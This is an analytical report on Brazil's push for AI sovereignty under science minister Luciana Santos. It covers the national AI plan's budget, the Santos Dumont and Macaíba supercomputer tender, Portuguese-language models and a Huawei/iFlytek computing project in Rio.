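# Luciana Santos on AI sovereignty: supercomputing, data centers and Portuguese-language models

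## Luciana Santos, the Brazilian AI plan and the argument for national capacity

Luciana Santos has headed Brazil's Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) since President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's current term began in January 2023, and is the first woman in the post. She belongs to the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) and comes from Pernambuco, in the northeast. She was previously a mayor and spent eight years as a federal deputy, with a seat on the science and technology committee.

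In that post she has argued for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build, run and control the AI it relies on without another state or a foreign company being able to cut off access. She believes Brazil needs its own supercomputers, its own infrastructure for public data and its own large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) sets out a budget for this.

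### The plan and its money

In March 2024, Lula asked the National Science and Technology Council for an AI plan, and Santos's ministry set up a task force to prepare it. The council approved the plan on 29 July. Lula received it the next day at the opening of a national science conference, according to *Governo mira a independência tecnológica com o Plano Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*, a report by Serpro, one of the two federal companies that store and process government data.

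The plan runs from 2024 to 2028 and totals R$23.03 billion, or about US$4 billion by the conversion in *Audiência Pública*, Santos's slides for a Senate hearing. *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's text of the plan, divides the money among five areas and a package of 31 short-term projects.

| Part of the plan | R$ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | 13.79 | 60% |
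| AI infrastructure and development | 5.79 | 25% |
| AI for public services | 1.76 | 8% |
| Public awareness, education and training | 1.15 | 5% |
| Short-term projects | 0.44 | 2% |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 | under 1% |

Most of this money is credit that borrowers must repay, not ordinary government spending. The credit totals R$12.72 billion and comes largely from the national development bank (BNDES) and the innovation agency Finep. The national science and technology fund (FNDCT) provides R$5.57 billion in grants. Another R$2.90 billion comes from the regular federal budget, but the council marked that figure as a projection that each year's budget would have to confirm. Private companies, state-owned companies and other sources cover the remaining R$1.85 billion.

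Santos told senators in September 2024 that, leaving out China and the United States, Brazil was investing as much as several European countries or more. The council's own comparison puts Germany at R$29 billion over seven years, France at R$14 billion up to 2030 and Italy at R$6 billion over five years. Those figures support her claim, but only loosely, because the periods differ, the programs cover different things, and more than half of the Brazilian total is loans.

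The sovereignty argument rests on three of the plan's goals. The plan reserves R$1.8 billion for a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world; R$1.4 billion for a program of national infrastructure for public data, including a "sovereign cloud"; and R$1.1 billion for curated Brazilian datasets and Portuguese-language models trained on them. Together these come to R$4.3 billion, less than a fifth of the plan's R$23 billion total.

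### The argument

Santos made her case in pieces, in a conference speech, two interviews and a Senate hearing between July 2024 and January 2026. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Brazil's public data are valuable, and large technology companies want them.
2. A country without its own computing power cannot train its own models.
3. Foreign models do not reflect Brazil's language and culture.
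4. Foreign suppliers set the prices, the rules and the terms of access.

Therefore Brazil must own the computers, the data infrastructure and the models on which its use of AI depends.

Santos's argument about data came first and comes up most often. Serpro reports that at the conference on 30 July 2024 she said big technology companies coveted Brazil's data and that the country would integrate it in its own cloud. She was more specific before the Senate's science committee on 4 September. The verbatim record, the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), shows her listing health records, income tax files, biodiversity data and the research of Embrapa, the state agricultural research company. Her best example was Embrapa, whose work helped turn the Cerrado savanna into soybean country. She said it was against the national interest for fifty years of such knowledge to end up with large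 companies abroad.

These data are plausibly worth a great deal, though Santos named no company that had tried to get them. Much of what keeps Brazil from using them is domestic. Lula complained at the same conference that government bodies keep their databases to themselves. Izalci Lucas, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party, told Santos at the hearing that the education department and the audit court give different answers to the same question. Santos conceded at the conference that the integration she wanted did not yet exist. A national cloud would keep the data in the country but would not by itself make the records consistent.

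In an interview broadcast on 2 August, Santos told Correio Braziliense (2024) that processing capacity is essential to AI. She argued in her Senate testimony that Brazil should develop its own solutions, and that this requires software built on robust infrastructure. She also said that many Brazilian AI specialists leave for foreign companies after finishing their doctorates, and that she expects better machines to keep some of them at home and perhaps attract others. By January 2026 she was also presenting the planned supercomputer as a tool for public administration. In an interview reported in *Supercomputador põe Brasil entre potências* (Corrêa, 2026), she said it would combine data on welfare payments, housing, school enrollment and court cases, and she still placed it among the world's five largest.

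A laboratory can train a model on machines rented from a foreign cloud company, so the claim that a country needs its own computers to do this is too strong if taken literally. The plan itself lists products that Brazilian firms already had in 2024, including NeuralMind's language model BERTimbau and a Portuguese and Spanish chatbot from Maritaca AI. Owning the computers protects a country against a supplier that raises prices or cuts off access, so the case for buying a supercomputer rests heavily on the claim about suppliers.

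Her claim about language and culture has become much more ambitious. In July 2024 she spoke of a cloud "with Brazilian language". In January 2026 she wanted a large language model with a Brazilian identity and free of outside biases, though a model trained on Brazilian text will pick up Brazilian biases. Between those two statements, she gave the Senate examples that were not about language. She said some problems are Brazil's own, and mentioned climate and the nearly 500,000 pupils a year who fail to finish secondary school. An early warning system for dropouts needs Brazilian attendance records but may not need a Brazilian language model. In these statements she offered no measurements of whether foreign models do worse in Brazilian Portuguese, although this can be tested.

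Her own words give the least support to the argument about suppliers. At the hearing she called the dispute then under way over Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet company, a matter of national sovereignty. She said that a handful of global companies decide what reaches people's social networks, and that a foreigner cannot simply announce that he will not obey Brazilian law. She made this argument about who sets the rules for online platforms in support of regulation. She did not discuss what AI suppliers charge or whether they might cut Brazil off.

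The argument could also apply to government computing, since a ministry that runs its services on a company's machines has reason to worry if that company will defy Brazilian law over a social network. Fernando Dueire, a senator from Santos's home state, had raised more direct examples earlier in the hearing when he mentioned the semiconductor shortages of the pandemic and the earthquakes in Taiwan. The plan also includes R$765 million for international partnerships to develop accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, citing dependence on foreign technology as the reason. The policy therefore reflects a concern about supply that Santos argued only indirectly.

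Izalci Lucas also asked Santos how the government would balance sovereignty over data with the efficiency and scale that established cloud companies offer. She cited the budget for the sovereign cloud, about R$1 billion for Serpro and its sister company Dataprev, and the value of the data, but did not address efficiency or scale. This leaves a gap in her argument, because the obvious drawback of independence is a national service that costs more or works less well, and a case for accepting that drawback needs some idea of how large it is.

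### What she means by sovereignty

When Santos discussed particular technologies, she asked for much less than self-sufficiency. Some of her more general statements do sound like a call for it, such as when she told the senators that the plan aims for Brazil to develop its own solutions and not buy them from abroad.

The previous government had decided to liquidate Ceitec, the state chipmaker, but Santos's government rescued it. Santos said Ceitec would make chips of medium complexity for electric vehicles and the energy transition, and would not attempt the most complex semiconductors. She argued that Brazil should master technology at whatever level of complexity it can reach. She defended an agreement with Barcelona's supercomputing center, saying that Brazil had yet to master some technologies and needed to develop them jointly. In January 2026 she also spoke warmly of a geostationary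 satellite that Brazil is developing with China.

The short-term projects are even less strict about using Brazilian technology. Santos told the committee that Brazilians had not developed most of the 31 applications. One of them, costing R$1.756 million, gives programmers at the state-owned bank Caixa Econômica Federal access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary.

Santos's idea of sovereignty is closer to having alternatives than to doing without foreigners. She is strict about keeping data in Brazilian hands and fairly strict about applications for Brazilian problems. She is pragmatic about hardware and thinks Brazil should own the machine, learn from building and running it, and work with partners on the parts it cannot make. This is a sensible position for a country that does not make advanced chips, but it falls short of sovereignty as defined above, because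 a Brazilian institute that owns a computer outright can still depend on a foreign company for every accelerator in it.

For any particular system, three questions show how far short:

- **Where does it stand?** A machine on Brazilian soil is within reach of Brazilian courts and regulators. A foreign company that runs it still answers to its own government as well.
- **Who operates it?** The operator decides who gets to use the system, can often see what they do with it, and can switch it off.
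- **Who supplies it, and could they withhold it?** This covers chips, software, maintenance and the models themselves.

The answers can differ for the same facility. A data center can be in Brazil but run by a US company. A public laboratory's supercomputer may be in Brazil and have a Brazilian operator but use foreign chips.

Withholding also varies in severity. A cloud provider can end a subscription overnight. A chip that Brazil has already bought keeps working after its maker's government bans further exports, so the damage comes later, when parts fail or the machine needs replacing. A model stored on a Brazilian computer also keeps running, though its developer may stop improving it. Santos's preference for alternatives is most useful here, because an owner with a second supplier ready is in a much better position than one without.

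### Lula's fourth term and the ministry

Lula has adopted the argument and puts it more bluntly. He won re-election on 25 October 2026 with 51.79% of the valid votes against 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports that Bolsonaro asked for the result to be annulled. In his victory speech, Lula promised more teaching of mathematics and engineering because he wanted to create a Brazilian AI rather than depend on Chinese or American AI. The Russian state outlet RT en Español carried the passage in Spanish in *Lula defiende una IA brasileña* (2026).

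He had also used the line in the campaign. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula* (2026) reports that he asked for AI in Portuguese on 5 September. Two weeks earlier, he had announced a supercomputer and a new phase of the PBIA in Macaíba, in the northeastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, as Sputnik Brasil's *Lula anuncia supercomputador no RN e nova fase do plano brasileiro* (2026) reported.

*Lula defende soberania digital* (Abrão, 2026) reports that Lula said in August that Brazil was ready for the age of AI but would not compete with China or the United States. That fits Santos's more modest reading of sovereignty. So does another part of the victory speech, in which he proposed using Brazil's renewable energy to attract data centers and requiring their owners to reserve part of them for Brazilian information. Such a rule would determine where the data are stored, but the owners could still operate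 the buildings and choose the equipment.

Santos may not be the one to carry this out. *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026), published on 2 December in the Recife newspaper JC, reports that Lula wants João Campos to run the MCTI. Campos, a former mayor of Recife, leads the Brazilian Socialist Party (PSB) and lost the race for governor of Pernambuco in October. His father held the same ministry in Lula's first term. JC expects the ministry to grow in the new term and links this to the plan for a Brazilian AI, which suggests that the policy would continue under a new minister from a different party.

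The next day, Bezerra de Melo (2026) wrote in *Lula se reúne com PCdoB na semana que vem* that Lula would meet Santos and the PCdoB's interim president, Nádia Campeão, the following week. Lula had already met Campos. Bezerra de Melo (2026) wrote in *João Campos vai à mesa com Lula* that the PSB might also gain key posts in the ministry that Lula's Workers' Party now controls.

Lula had not announced a decision by 7 December. Gaudêncio (2026) reported that day in *Lula deve anunciar ministros na próxima semana; João Campos está entre cotados* that Lula planned to name more ministers from the week of 13 December, and that Campos was a contender for the post Santos still held. The new term begins on 5 January 2027, and whoever leads the ministry then will have to deal with a suspended tender for its main supercomputer.

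## Santos Dumont and the tender for a new supercomputer

Brazil already has a research supercomputer, Santos Dumont. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC), a federal institute in Petrópolis, north of Rio de Janeiro, has run it since 2015, and researchers around the country apply for time on it. The original machine could do 1.1 petaflops, or 1.1 quadrillion calculations a second, and cost R$50 million to R$60 million, according to *Brazil Lays The Hardware Foundation For Its AI Ambitions*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform.

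In 2024, the government set a target of having a top-five supercomputer and planned to reach it by enlarging Santos Dumont over the plan's five years. Eviden, a subsidiary of the French company Atos, carried out the first enlargement in July 2025. Atos' *Santos Dumont, LNCC supercomputer, receives fourfold upgrade* (2025) presented it as a step toward one of the largest supercomputers in the world.

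### The 2025 upgrade

The upgrade brought Santos Dumont to 18.85 petaflops. The builder calls this a fourfold increase, which would mean the machine started at about 4.7 petaflops. The Next Platform puts the earlier figure at 1.5, which would make the increase more than twelvefold, but its figures are inconsistent, so the builder's is safer to use.

According to The Next Platform, the new hardware Eviden installed includes 392 Nvidia H100 AI accelerators, 36 AMD MI300A chips and some nodes with only ordinary processors. The Next Platform sees the mix as a hedge between suppliers and a testbed for a much larger purchase. The mix makes sense as a testbed but offers little protection as a hedge, because more than nine in ten of the accelerators are Nvidia's and AMD is also a US company.

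Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, paid the R$100 million bill for the upgrade. It is unclear how much of the machine's capacity Petrobras gets in return. The upgrade became public in March 2024, four months before the AI plan existed, so it would probably have gone ahead without the plan. Atos nonetheless counts it as part of the plan's first step.

### What a place in the ranking means

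Supercomputers are usually compared using the TOP500, a list published twice a year. Operators run a standard program that solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic (about 16 significant digits), and the list ranks the machines by their measured speed. According to a reader's comment on The Next Platform's article, Santos Dumont ranked 107th in June 2025, with 14.3 petaflops. That made it the second fastest in Brazil, behind Petrobras's Pégaso.

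Italy's Leonardo ranked tenth on the June 2025 TOP500 list, with about 241 petaflops, and Microsoft's Eagle ranked fifth, with 561. Santos Dumont would have needed to be 17 times as fast to enter the top ten and 39 times as fast to enter the top five.

A supercomputer also falls in the ranking when other countries and companies build bigger machines. Leonardo dropped from fourth in June 2023 to tenth two years later, although it had not become any slower. A government that promises a rank several years ahead is therefore promising to outbuild rivals whose plans it mostly does not know.

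Even a high place on the TOP500 would be a poor measure of a computer's capacity for AI. Training a language model means multiplying enormous tables of numbers, and it tolerates small rounding errors, so engineers use 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic, which chips can do much faster than 64-bit arithmetic. The Next Platform's rule of thumb is that a chip can do eight 8-bit calculations in the time it takes to do one 64-bit calculation, though the gap can be much wider on chips designed for AI. A computer can therefore train models quickly and still rank low on the list. Most of the big technology companies' AI data centers are not on the list, and The Next Platform assumed that Brazil's top-five goal excluded them.

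### From the top five to Macaíba

Santos was still talking about the top five in January 2026. By August the government wanted a separate machine that would rank in the top ten for AI. Vilela (2026) reported in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* that the government had chosen the Augusto Severo science park in Macaíba, near Natal, and put the cost at just over R$1 billion. The park is linked to the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, but the LNCC kept technical responsibility for the project.

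The budget shrank along with the target, from R$1.8 billion for a top-five machine in the 2024 plan to R$959 million in the tender for Macaíba. This was partly because the government had decided to add a Chinese system. On 12 August, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) described the new plan as one American machine and one Chinese machine, for about R$2 billion together.

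The government expected the Macaíba machine to reach 7,200 petaflops and start work in 2027, according to El Destape's *Brasil lanza una licitación millonaria para construir una de las diez supercomputadoras* (2026). That figure is believable for low-precision arithmetic but cannot be a 64-bit speed. El Capitan in California, the fastest computer on the June 2025 TOP500, reached about 1,700 petaflops and draws around 30 megawatts, while the Macaíba site has a limit of 3 megawatts. El Destape does not give the precision, so readers cannot check whether 7,200 petaflops is enough for the top ten.

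The tender documents do not settle the matter either. The LNCC's support foundation, FACC, is handling the purchase. Its *Termo de Referência* (2026), which officials of both bodies signed on 19 August, gives the original terms. They set no minimum speed for the AI tests. The accelerators must be able to do 16-bit arithmetic, but 64-bit is only desirable, so the winning machine could be slow on the TOP500's test or never enter the list.

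Bidders compete on MLPerf, a set of standard tests that measure how fast a system trains and runs language models such as Meta's Llama. In each test the best bidder gets full marks and the others get a proportion of that. This works well if there are several strong bidders, but a sole bidder would get full marks for speed however slow its machine was.

### How the tender works

The money comes from the FNDCT through Finep. *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that FACC's agreement with Finep covers R$960 million and runs until August 2030.

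Under the original terms, speed in training and running language models counted for 60% of the technical score, delivery time for 15%, energy efficiency and storage for 10% each, and hours of expert mentoring for 5%. The technical score made up 70% of the final mark and price the other 30%.

FACC later changed this in an erratum. Technical quality still counts for 70%, but national production now counts for 20% and price for 10%. Under the original formula, a bidder's price score was 100 times the lowest price divided by its own price. A company that charged 20% more than its cheapest rival would have lost 5 points out of 100 in the final mark. If FACC keeps that formula, the same company would now lose less than 2 points, and national production is worth up to 20.

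A bidder earns the production points by showing that its servers comply with the Processo Produtivo Básico (PPB), a set of manufacturing steps that a company must carry out in Brazil. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* that the erratum lists the documents that prove compliance but does not clearly explain how FACC will convert them into a score. Queiroz also found an arithmetic error in the new technical table, where six criteria listed as totaling 80% add up to 75%. Both faults are small, but in a purchase of this size a losing bidder could use them to challenge the result.

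FACC will pay in three installments of about R$320 million each. The first is due when the contract is signed, the second after final acceptance of the machine and the third a year after that. The supplier must provide a guarantee for the whole advance, so Brazil should get its money back if the computer never arrives. Queiroz found that the separate guarantee for the rest of the contract is 10% of the contract's value in the terms but 5% in the draft contract, a difference of about R$48 million.

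Bidders also face a risk, since FACC will suspend payments if the public funder drops the project. The tender puts everything from accelerators to five years of support in a single lot and bars consortia. This makes one company responsible for the result but may exclude smaller firms that could do the job together.

The most awkward clause for a project about sovereignty covers the temporary system to be used until the supercomputer arrives. The original terms gave the supplier 90 days from signing to provide an equivalent system with at least 5% of the offered capacity, so that Brazilian teams could begin training language models. The erratum extended this to 180 days and allowed the system to be remote, including in a cloud or at the manufacturer's site. Queiroz points out that the documents do not clearly require it to be in Brazil.

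The FACC terms also bar the supplier from sending user data, logs or results outside the buyer's own computing environment without permission. That is hard to reconcile with hosting the interim system in the supplier's cloud, where the data would be outside that environment from the start.

### The delays

FACC was due to open the proposals on 8 October 2026 but moved the date to 4 November, after the presidential runoff. Queiroz looked for an electoral motive and found no evidence of one in the documents, which indicated substantial changes in the rules. On 29 October FACC canceled the November session. It said it would consolidate the technical specifications and republish the tender, with a new period of 35 working days for proposals, but it set no date.

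Meanwhile, the ministry certified CESAR, an innovation center in Recife, as a national supercomputing center on 1 December, according to Moraes (2026) in *MCTI certifica CESAR como Centro Nacional de Supercomputação*. The certification makes CESAR part of SINAPAD, the national network of high-performance computing centers, but does not speed up the purchase for Macaíba.

If FACC signs a contract on 1 March 2027, delivery could take until 2 August 2028, because the terms allow up to 520 days. Signing by then would be quick, because even if FACC had republished the tender on 7 December, companies would have had until late January to bid, leaving FACC about a month to evaluate the proposals and deal with appeals.

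A faster supplier could deliver within 360 days, by 24 February 2028. The original scoring encouraged this by giving slower bids no points for delivery time, but the erratum has left it unclear how FACC will treat bids offering delivery in 361 to 520 days. After installation, the LNCC has to test the machine, and final acceptance comes 30 days after provisional acceptance. Researchers could easily be waiting until late 2028, the last year of the AI plan, for a computer the government had promised for 2027.

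On the same timetable, the interim system would have to be ready by 28 August 2027. Brazil could spend most of the following year training its new language models on a computer abroad run by a foreign supplier.

### Who would control the machine

The finished computer would do well on two of the tests of sovereignty set out earlier, because it would stand in Brazil and a Brazilian public laboratory would be in charge of it. The FACC terms would also make it difficult for a supplier to switch the machine off from abroad, since they forbid remote updates without the buyer's approval and require perpetual, irrevocable licenses for the essential software. To keep Brazilian models from being trapped on the supplier's equipment, the terms disqualify any bidder that cannot ensure that models trained on the machine will run on other companies' hardware.

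Supply is the weak point. The PPB production rule rewards manufacturing in Brazil, which may bring jobs and some skills in building servers. But as Queiroz notes, a company can comply with the rule while importing the accelerators, which determine most of the machine's performance. A foreign company will still design the chips, set their price and decide when to stop supporting them, no matter who assembles the servers.

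That company is likely to be Nvidia. El Destape cites Brazilian media reports that only Nvidia has the technology to meet the requirements. FACC's software list gives this some support, as it names several Nvidia products, including the CUDA toolkit that programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips. Each is marked "or equivalent", but a rival has to prove the equivalence or face disqualification. AMD evidently thinks it has a chance. GDA's *Amd quer fornecer chips para supercomputador do brasil* (2026), a story from the newspaper O Globo, reported in September that AMD wanted to supply the chips.

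An AMD victory would give Brazil a second experienced supplier and perhaps a better price next time. It would do little to protect Brazil from US export restrictions, which apply to both companies' accelerators, even those made in Taiwan. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced accelerators most countries, including Brazil, could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, so American policy also affects the Chinese alternative.

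Brazil had no say in either decision. If Washington tightened the rules between the signing of the contract and delivery, the guarantee would protect the first R$320 million but would not ensure that the computer arrived. Once the chips are in Macaíba, only repairs remain at risk. The five-year warranty includes spare parts, but the supplier could provide them only while it was still allowed to export them.

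The stated aim was a machine that didn't depend on any single supplier, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026). Awarding a single contract to one company seems poorly suited to that aim. One provision in the FACC terms would help, as it invites the supplier to share the designs of its earlier servers so that Brazilian engineers could learn to combine accelerators from different makers in future machines. Sharing is optional, and the original terms promise extra marks for it under criterion 8, but criterion 8 in the scoring table is delivery time. A bidder that shared its designs would apparently have earned no extra marks, which FACC could correct when it republishes the tender.

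A supercomputer can still be useful to Brazil even if much of its technology is foreign. Rafael Franco, who runs the software company Alphacode, made this case to Strickland and Borges (2026), in *Supercomputador fortalece soberania brasileira em IA*. Brazilian institutions that need a lot of computing power now turn to foreign companies and have to accept their prices, rules and availability. Franco argued that a machine in Brazil reduces that dependence and creates a national alternative, but he conceded that the chips, much of the software and many other parts of the supply chain would remain foreign.

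This seems right, and it is close to Santos's own idea of sovereignty. How well the argument holds depends on how much computing time each user gets. The government wants the machine to serve ministries, universities, research centers and companies, all of which would share 3 megawatts of equipment. That could be plenty for adapting existing models and training modest ones. Anyone who needs more than their share will still have to rent computing time elsewhere. Until the new machine opens, the LNCC's own alternative to renting is Santos Dumont, which has 392 H100s.

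## Models in Brazilian Portuguese and the project with Huawei and iFlytek

Training large language models in Brazilian Portuguese is one of the main uses the government plans for its new computers. The AI plan's R$1.1 billion for datasets and models combines FNDCT grants and loans with private money. A government budget table from April 2025 still listed the full amount. The Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia wanted a "robust" model within 12 months, by about mid-2025. In August 2026, a year after that deadline, the government was still presenting the national model as a future project.

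The council did not say which institution would build it, but the LNCC evidently expected to take part. The LNCC's *Brazil Debates the Future of Portuguese-Language Artificial Intelligence at Seminar* reports that LNCC researcher Laurent Dardenne presented a Brazilian Portuguese model as part of the laboratory's vision.

The MCTI told Strickland and Borges that national models are fundamental to the education of children and young people because they ensure respect for each region's cultural and social peculiarities. It also expects the new supercomputer to bring more AI to gov.br, the federal portal for public services. The gov.br goal looks easier than the educational one, since an assistant on a portal mostly needs current rules and access to the right records. A model that respects the differences between regions needs text from all of them, and one trained mainly on text from São Paulo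 and Rio could miss those differences as badly as an American one.

### Ways to get a Portuguese model

Training from scratch gives a country the most control and costs the most. The developers choose all the text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, from random starting values. In 2024, Meta reported using 6.4 million hours of H100 time to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Santos Dumont, with 392 H100s, would need almost two years to do the same, and nobody else could use those chips in the meantime. The Macaíba machine could do it in between five weeks and five months, depending on the numerical precision at which its promised 7,200 petaflops are measured.

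Portuguese text is also scarce at this scale. For *Tucano* (2024), Kluge Corrêa, Sen, Falk and colleagues assembled 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Portuguese and trained small models on them from scratch, the largest with 2.4 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. A Brazilian model trained on that much text would have to learn largely from other languages, even if Brazilians trained it from scratch. The Tucano team trained its models on a computer at the University of Bonn, in Germany, which illustrates Santos's point about computing power.

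It takes much less computing to start with a foreign model whose developer has published the parameters and train it further on Portuguese. Pires, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues did this for *Sabiá* (2023), the first in a series of models from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI. They started from two American models, GPT-J and LLaMA, and used at most 3% of the computing used to train the originals. At that ratio, Santos Dumont could train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on Portuguese in about three weeks.

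Brazil could keep using a model it had downloaded, but the model would still reflect decisions about its original training data that Brazil may not be able to inspect. This method therefore cannot guarantee the model free of outside biases that Santos wants.

For a single task, developers can adjust an existing model with a few thousand examples, often within days on a handful of accelerators. They can also leave the model unchanged and supply the relevant documents with each question. The council's plan includes a pilot at the federal revenue service that uses language models to help classify and judge tax disputes. The pilot's budget is R$500,000, less than 0.05% of the money for Portuguese models.

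*Efficient Deployment of a 685B-Parameter Open-Source LLM on the Brazilian Santos Dumont* describes Carcará, a service for the LNCC's academic users that runs a very large open model on just four H100s. The engineers used quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Using an existing model spared Brazil the training, and running it on the LNCC's own machine lets researchers keep their questions in the country.

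### What Brazil has built

The best-known Brazilian models come from companies and from state and city governments. An article on the legal site Mondaq describes SoberanIA, a project from the northeastern state of Piauí, as a Portuguese-language model trained in Brazil on local data. That would keep the data and the training under Brazilian jurisdiction, but the description does not rule out that the team started from a foreign base model.

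Rio de Janeiro's city government has been more open about which model it started from. It released Rio-3.5-Open-397B, which AI-Radar's *The Rio-3.5-Open-397B Model* describes as a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AI-Radar presents this as a step toward data sovereignty, which it could be if the city runs the model on machines it controls. Most of the model's knowledge will still come from Alibaba's training.

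The private model Amazônia IA is called Brazilian, but its developer, the startup WideLabs, trained it on Oracle's cloud. A US company therefore operated the computers, even though Oracle has data centers in Brazil. Maritaca sells access to its later Sabiá models as a service. A ministry that used them would have a contract with a Brazilian supplier under Brazilian law, but it would still be exposed if the company raised its prices or closed.

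These models are separate from the federal one in the AI plan, so Brazil may have several usable models before the federal one is ready. The government may make more progress by funding and testing them than by waiting for its own.

### Whether local data makes a better model

The best evidence for Santos's claim comes from the Sabiá experiment. Pires and colleagues tested their models on 14 Portuguese datasets, some originally written in Portuguese and others translated from English. Further training in Portuguese produced large gains, and their biggest model performed about as well as GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. The team compared results on the original and translated datasets to separate skill in the language from knowledge about Brazil, and found that most of the benefit came from knowledge.

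That result also supports a warning from Rafael Franco, the software executive who saw the supercomputer as a national alternative. He told Strickland and Borges that a model can understand Portuguese without understanding the Brazilian context, such as legislation, public services, consumer behavior and regional differences. A chatbot could write flawless Portuguese and still send someone to the wrong office to claim a benefit. Franco also said that national technology is not automatically safer or more efficient, because the results depend on the data and the methods.

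Brazilian law is a good test because foreign developers have little reason to concentrate on it. For *Juru* (2024), Malaquias Junior and colleagues further trained Mistral-7B, a small French model, on 1.9 billion tokens from Brazilian legal sources. The model got better at legal questions but worse at general knowledge, in both Portuguese and English. This is a drawback for a single national model meant to serve courts, schools and hospitals. Several specialized models might do better, and the government says it wants models for particular sectors.

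Laws and benefit rules also change after training ends. A model trained on last year's rules will get this year's wrong, wherever it was developed, unless someone gives it the new text. For many public services, an accurate and searchable database of current rules may be more useful than a new model.

In their *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), Abonizio, Almeida, Laitz and colleagues reported that Maritaca's Brazilian model performed on average about as well as the leading models of the time, at a third to a quarter of the price per token. This was an impressive result for a small company, but Maritaca was testing its own product. Leading models have also improved enormously in the two years since, so Sabiá-3's scores cannot show whether a Brazilian model can beat the best foreign ones in 2026.

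Besides the problem of old scores, many popular Portuguese tests are a poor guide to how good a model is. The Tucano team found that results on them barely improved as its models trained on more text. A useful comparison would test a Brazilian model, the foreign model it started from and a current leading model on the same new tasks, such as answering questions about a state's tax rules or a town's health services. This would cost very little compared with R$1.1 billion, and the government could do it before deciding how much of the money to spend on training.

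This argument is also in some tension with Santos's argument about data. If Brazil publishes its curated datasets, foreign companies can use them to improve their own models, which would help Brazilian users but give those companies the material she wants to protect. If Brazil keeps the datasets closed, universities and small Brazilian companies will need a way to access them. The plan's goal of a larger supply of national datasets is compatible with either choice.

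### The August 2026 package

On 12 August 2026, Santos announced the switch to one American and one Chinese supercomputer and said both would rank among the ten most powerful in the world, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. Lula announced the package eight days later. The American system is the one planned for Macaíba. The Chinese one is part of a project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek. Ayres reported for Reuters that the government would use it primarily to develop general and sector-specific language models.

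The Brazilian partner in Rio is the Rede Nacional de Ensino e Pesquisa (RNP), which runs the country's research and education network. Huawei will lead the construction of an advanced computing campus for RNP, according to Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026). The government has explained less about the role of iFlytek, a Chinese company that specializes in speech recognition and language models. iFlytek is one of the few companies that have trained their own models on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, so its experience would be valuable to a Brazilian team starting out on the same chips.

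The project will probably use Huawei's Ascend accelerators, because the company would struggle to offer anything else. Folha reports that US rules still require permission to supply certain advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, even if the chips are for use in Brazil.

RNP is a slightly odd choice to host the national model. RNP's *Mais GPUs mais ciencia* assigns large models and large-scale training to the LNCC, medium models to regional computing centers and small ones to RNP's own cloud. The Rio project gives RNP a much bigger job, but the tender terms from the LNCC (2026) still list large language models among the purposes of the Macaíba machine, so two federal bodies have a claim to the same task.

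News reports also disagreed about the size of the package:

| Source | Total | Main parts |
|---|---|---|
| Diário de Notícias | R$2.2 billion | About R$1 billion for Macaíba, R$1.3 billion for Rio |
| China Economic Review | R$2.3 billion | About R$1 billion for Macaíba, R$1.3 billion for Rio |
| Jornal de Brasília | R$2.5 billion | R$1 billion for a supercomputer, over R$1.3 billion for computing and chips |

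The totals in Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* and China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026) probably differ only by rounding. Vilela puts the Rio project at R$1.276 billion over five years. Adding the R$959 million in the Macaíba tender gives R$2.235 billion, while rounding both amounts before adding them gives R$2.3 billion. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gives a higher total of R$2.5 billion, but the parts it lists add up to only a little over R$2.3 billion. The difference may be money for chips that the other reports left out.

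Folha reports that the Rio funding came from a surplus in the existing budget for buying a supercomputer. The 2024 plan set aside R$1.8 billion for that purpose, and the Macaíba tender leaves R$841 million of it, about two-thirds of what Rio needs. The government will have to find the rest elsewhere, and the five-year project will continue after the plan ends in 2028.

The chip work is mostly a separate effort. According to Vilela, the Instituto Eldorado in Campinas will lead it, in cooperation with Barcelona. It will use RISC-V, an open standard for a processor's basic instructions. Anyone can design a RISC-V chip without paying for a license, but making it still requires a factory, and the most advanced factories are abroad. The MCTI expects the work to take 10 to 15 years. The goal in the 2024 plan was for Brazil to develop accelerators through international partnerships within 24 months.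 The new estimate is far more realistic, but it means that Brazilian chips will come too late for either of the new computers.

The government says the Rio project will include technology transfer, joint research, training for Brazilian professionals and a "sovereign" software stack (the layers of software between the chips and the finished application). These promises are hard to check without a contract. On 16 November, Folha reported that RNP and its partners were still adjusting their memorandum of collaboration, although the project is due to start operating in July 2027.

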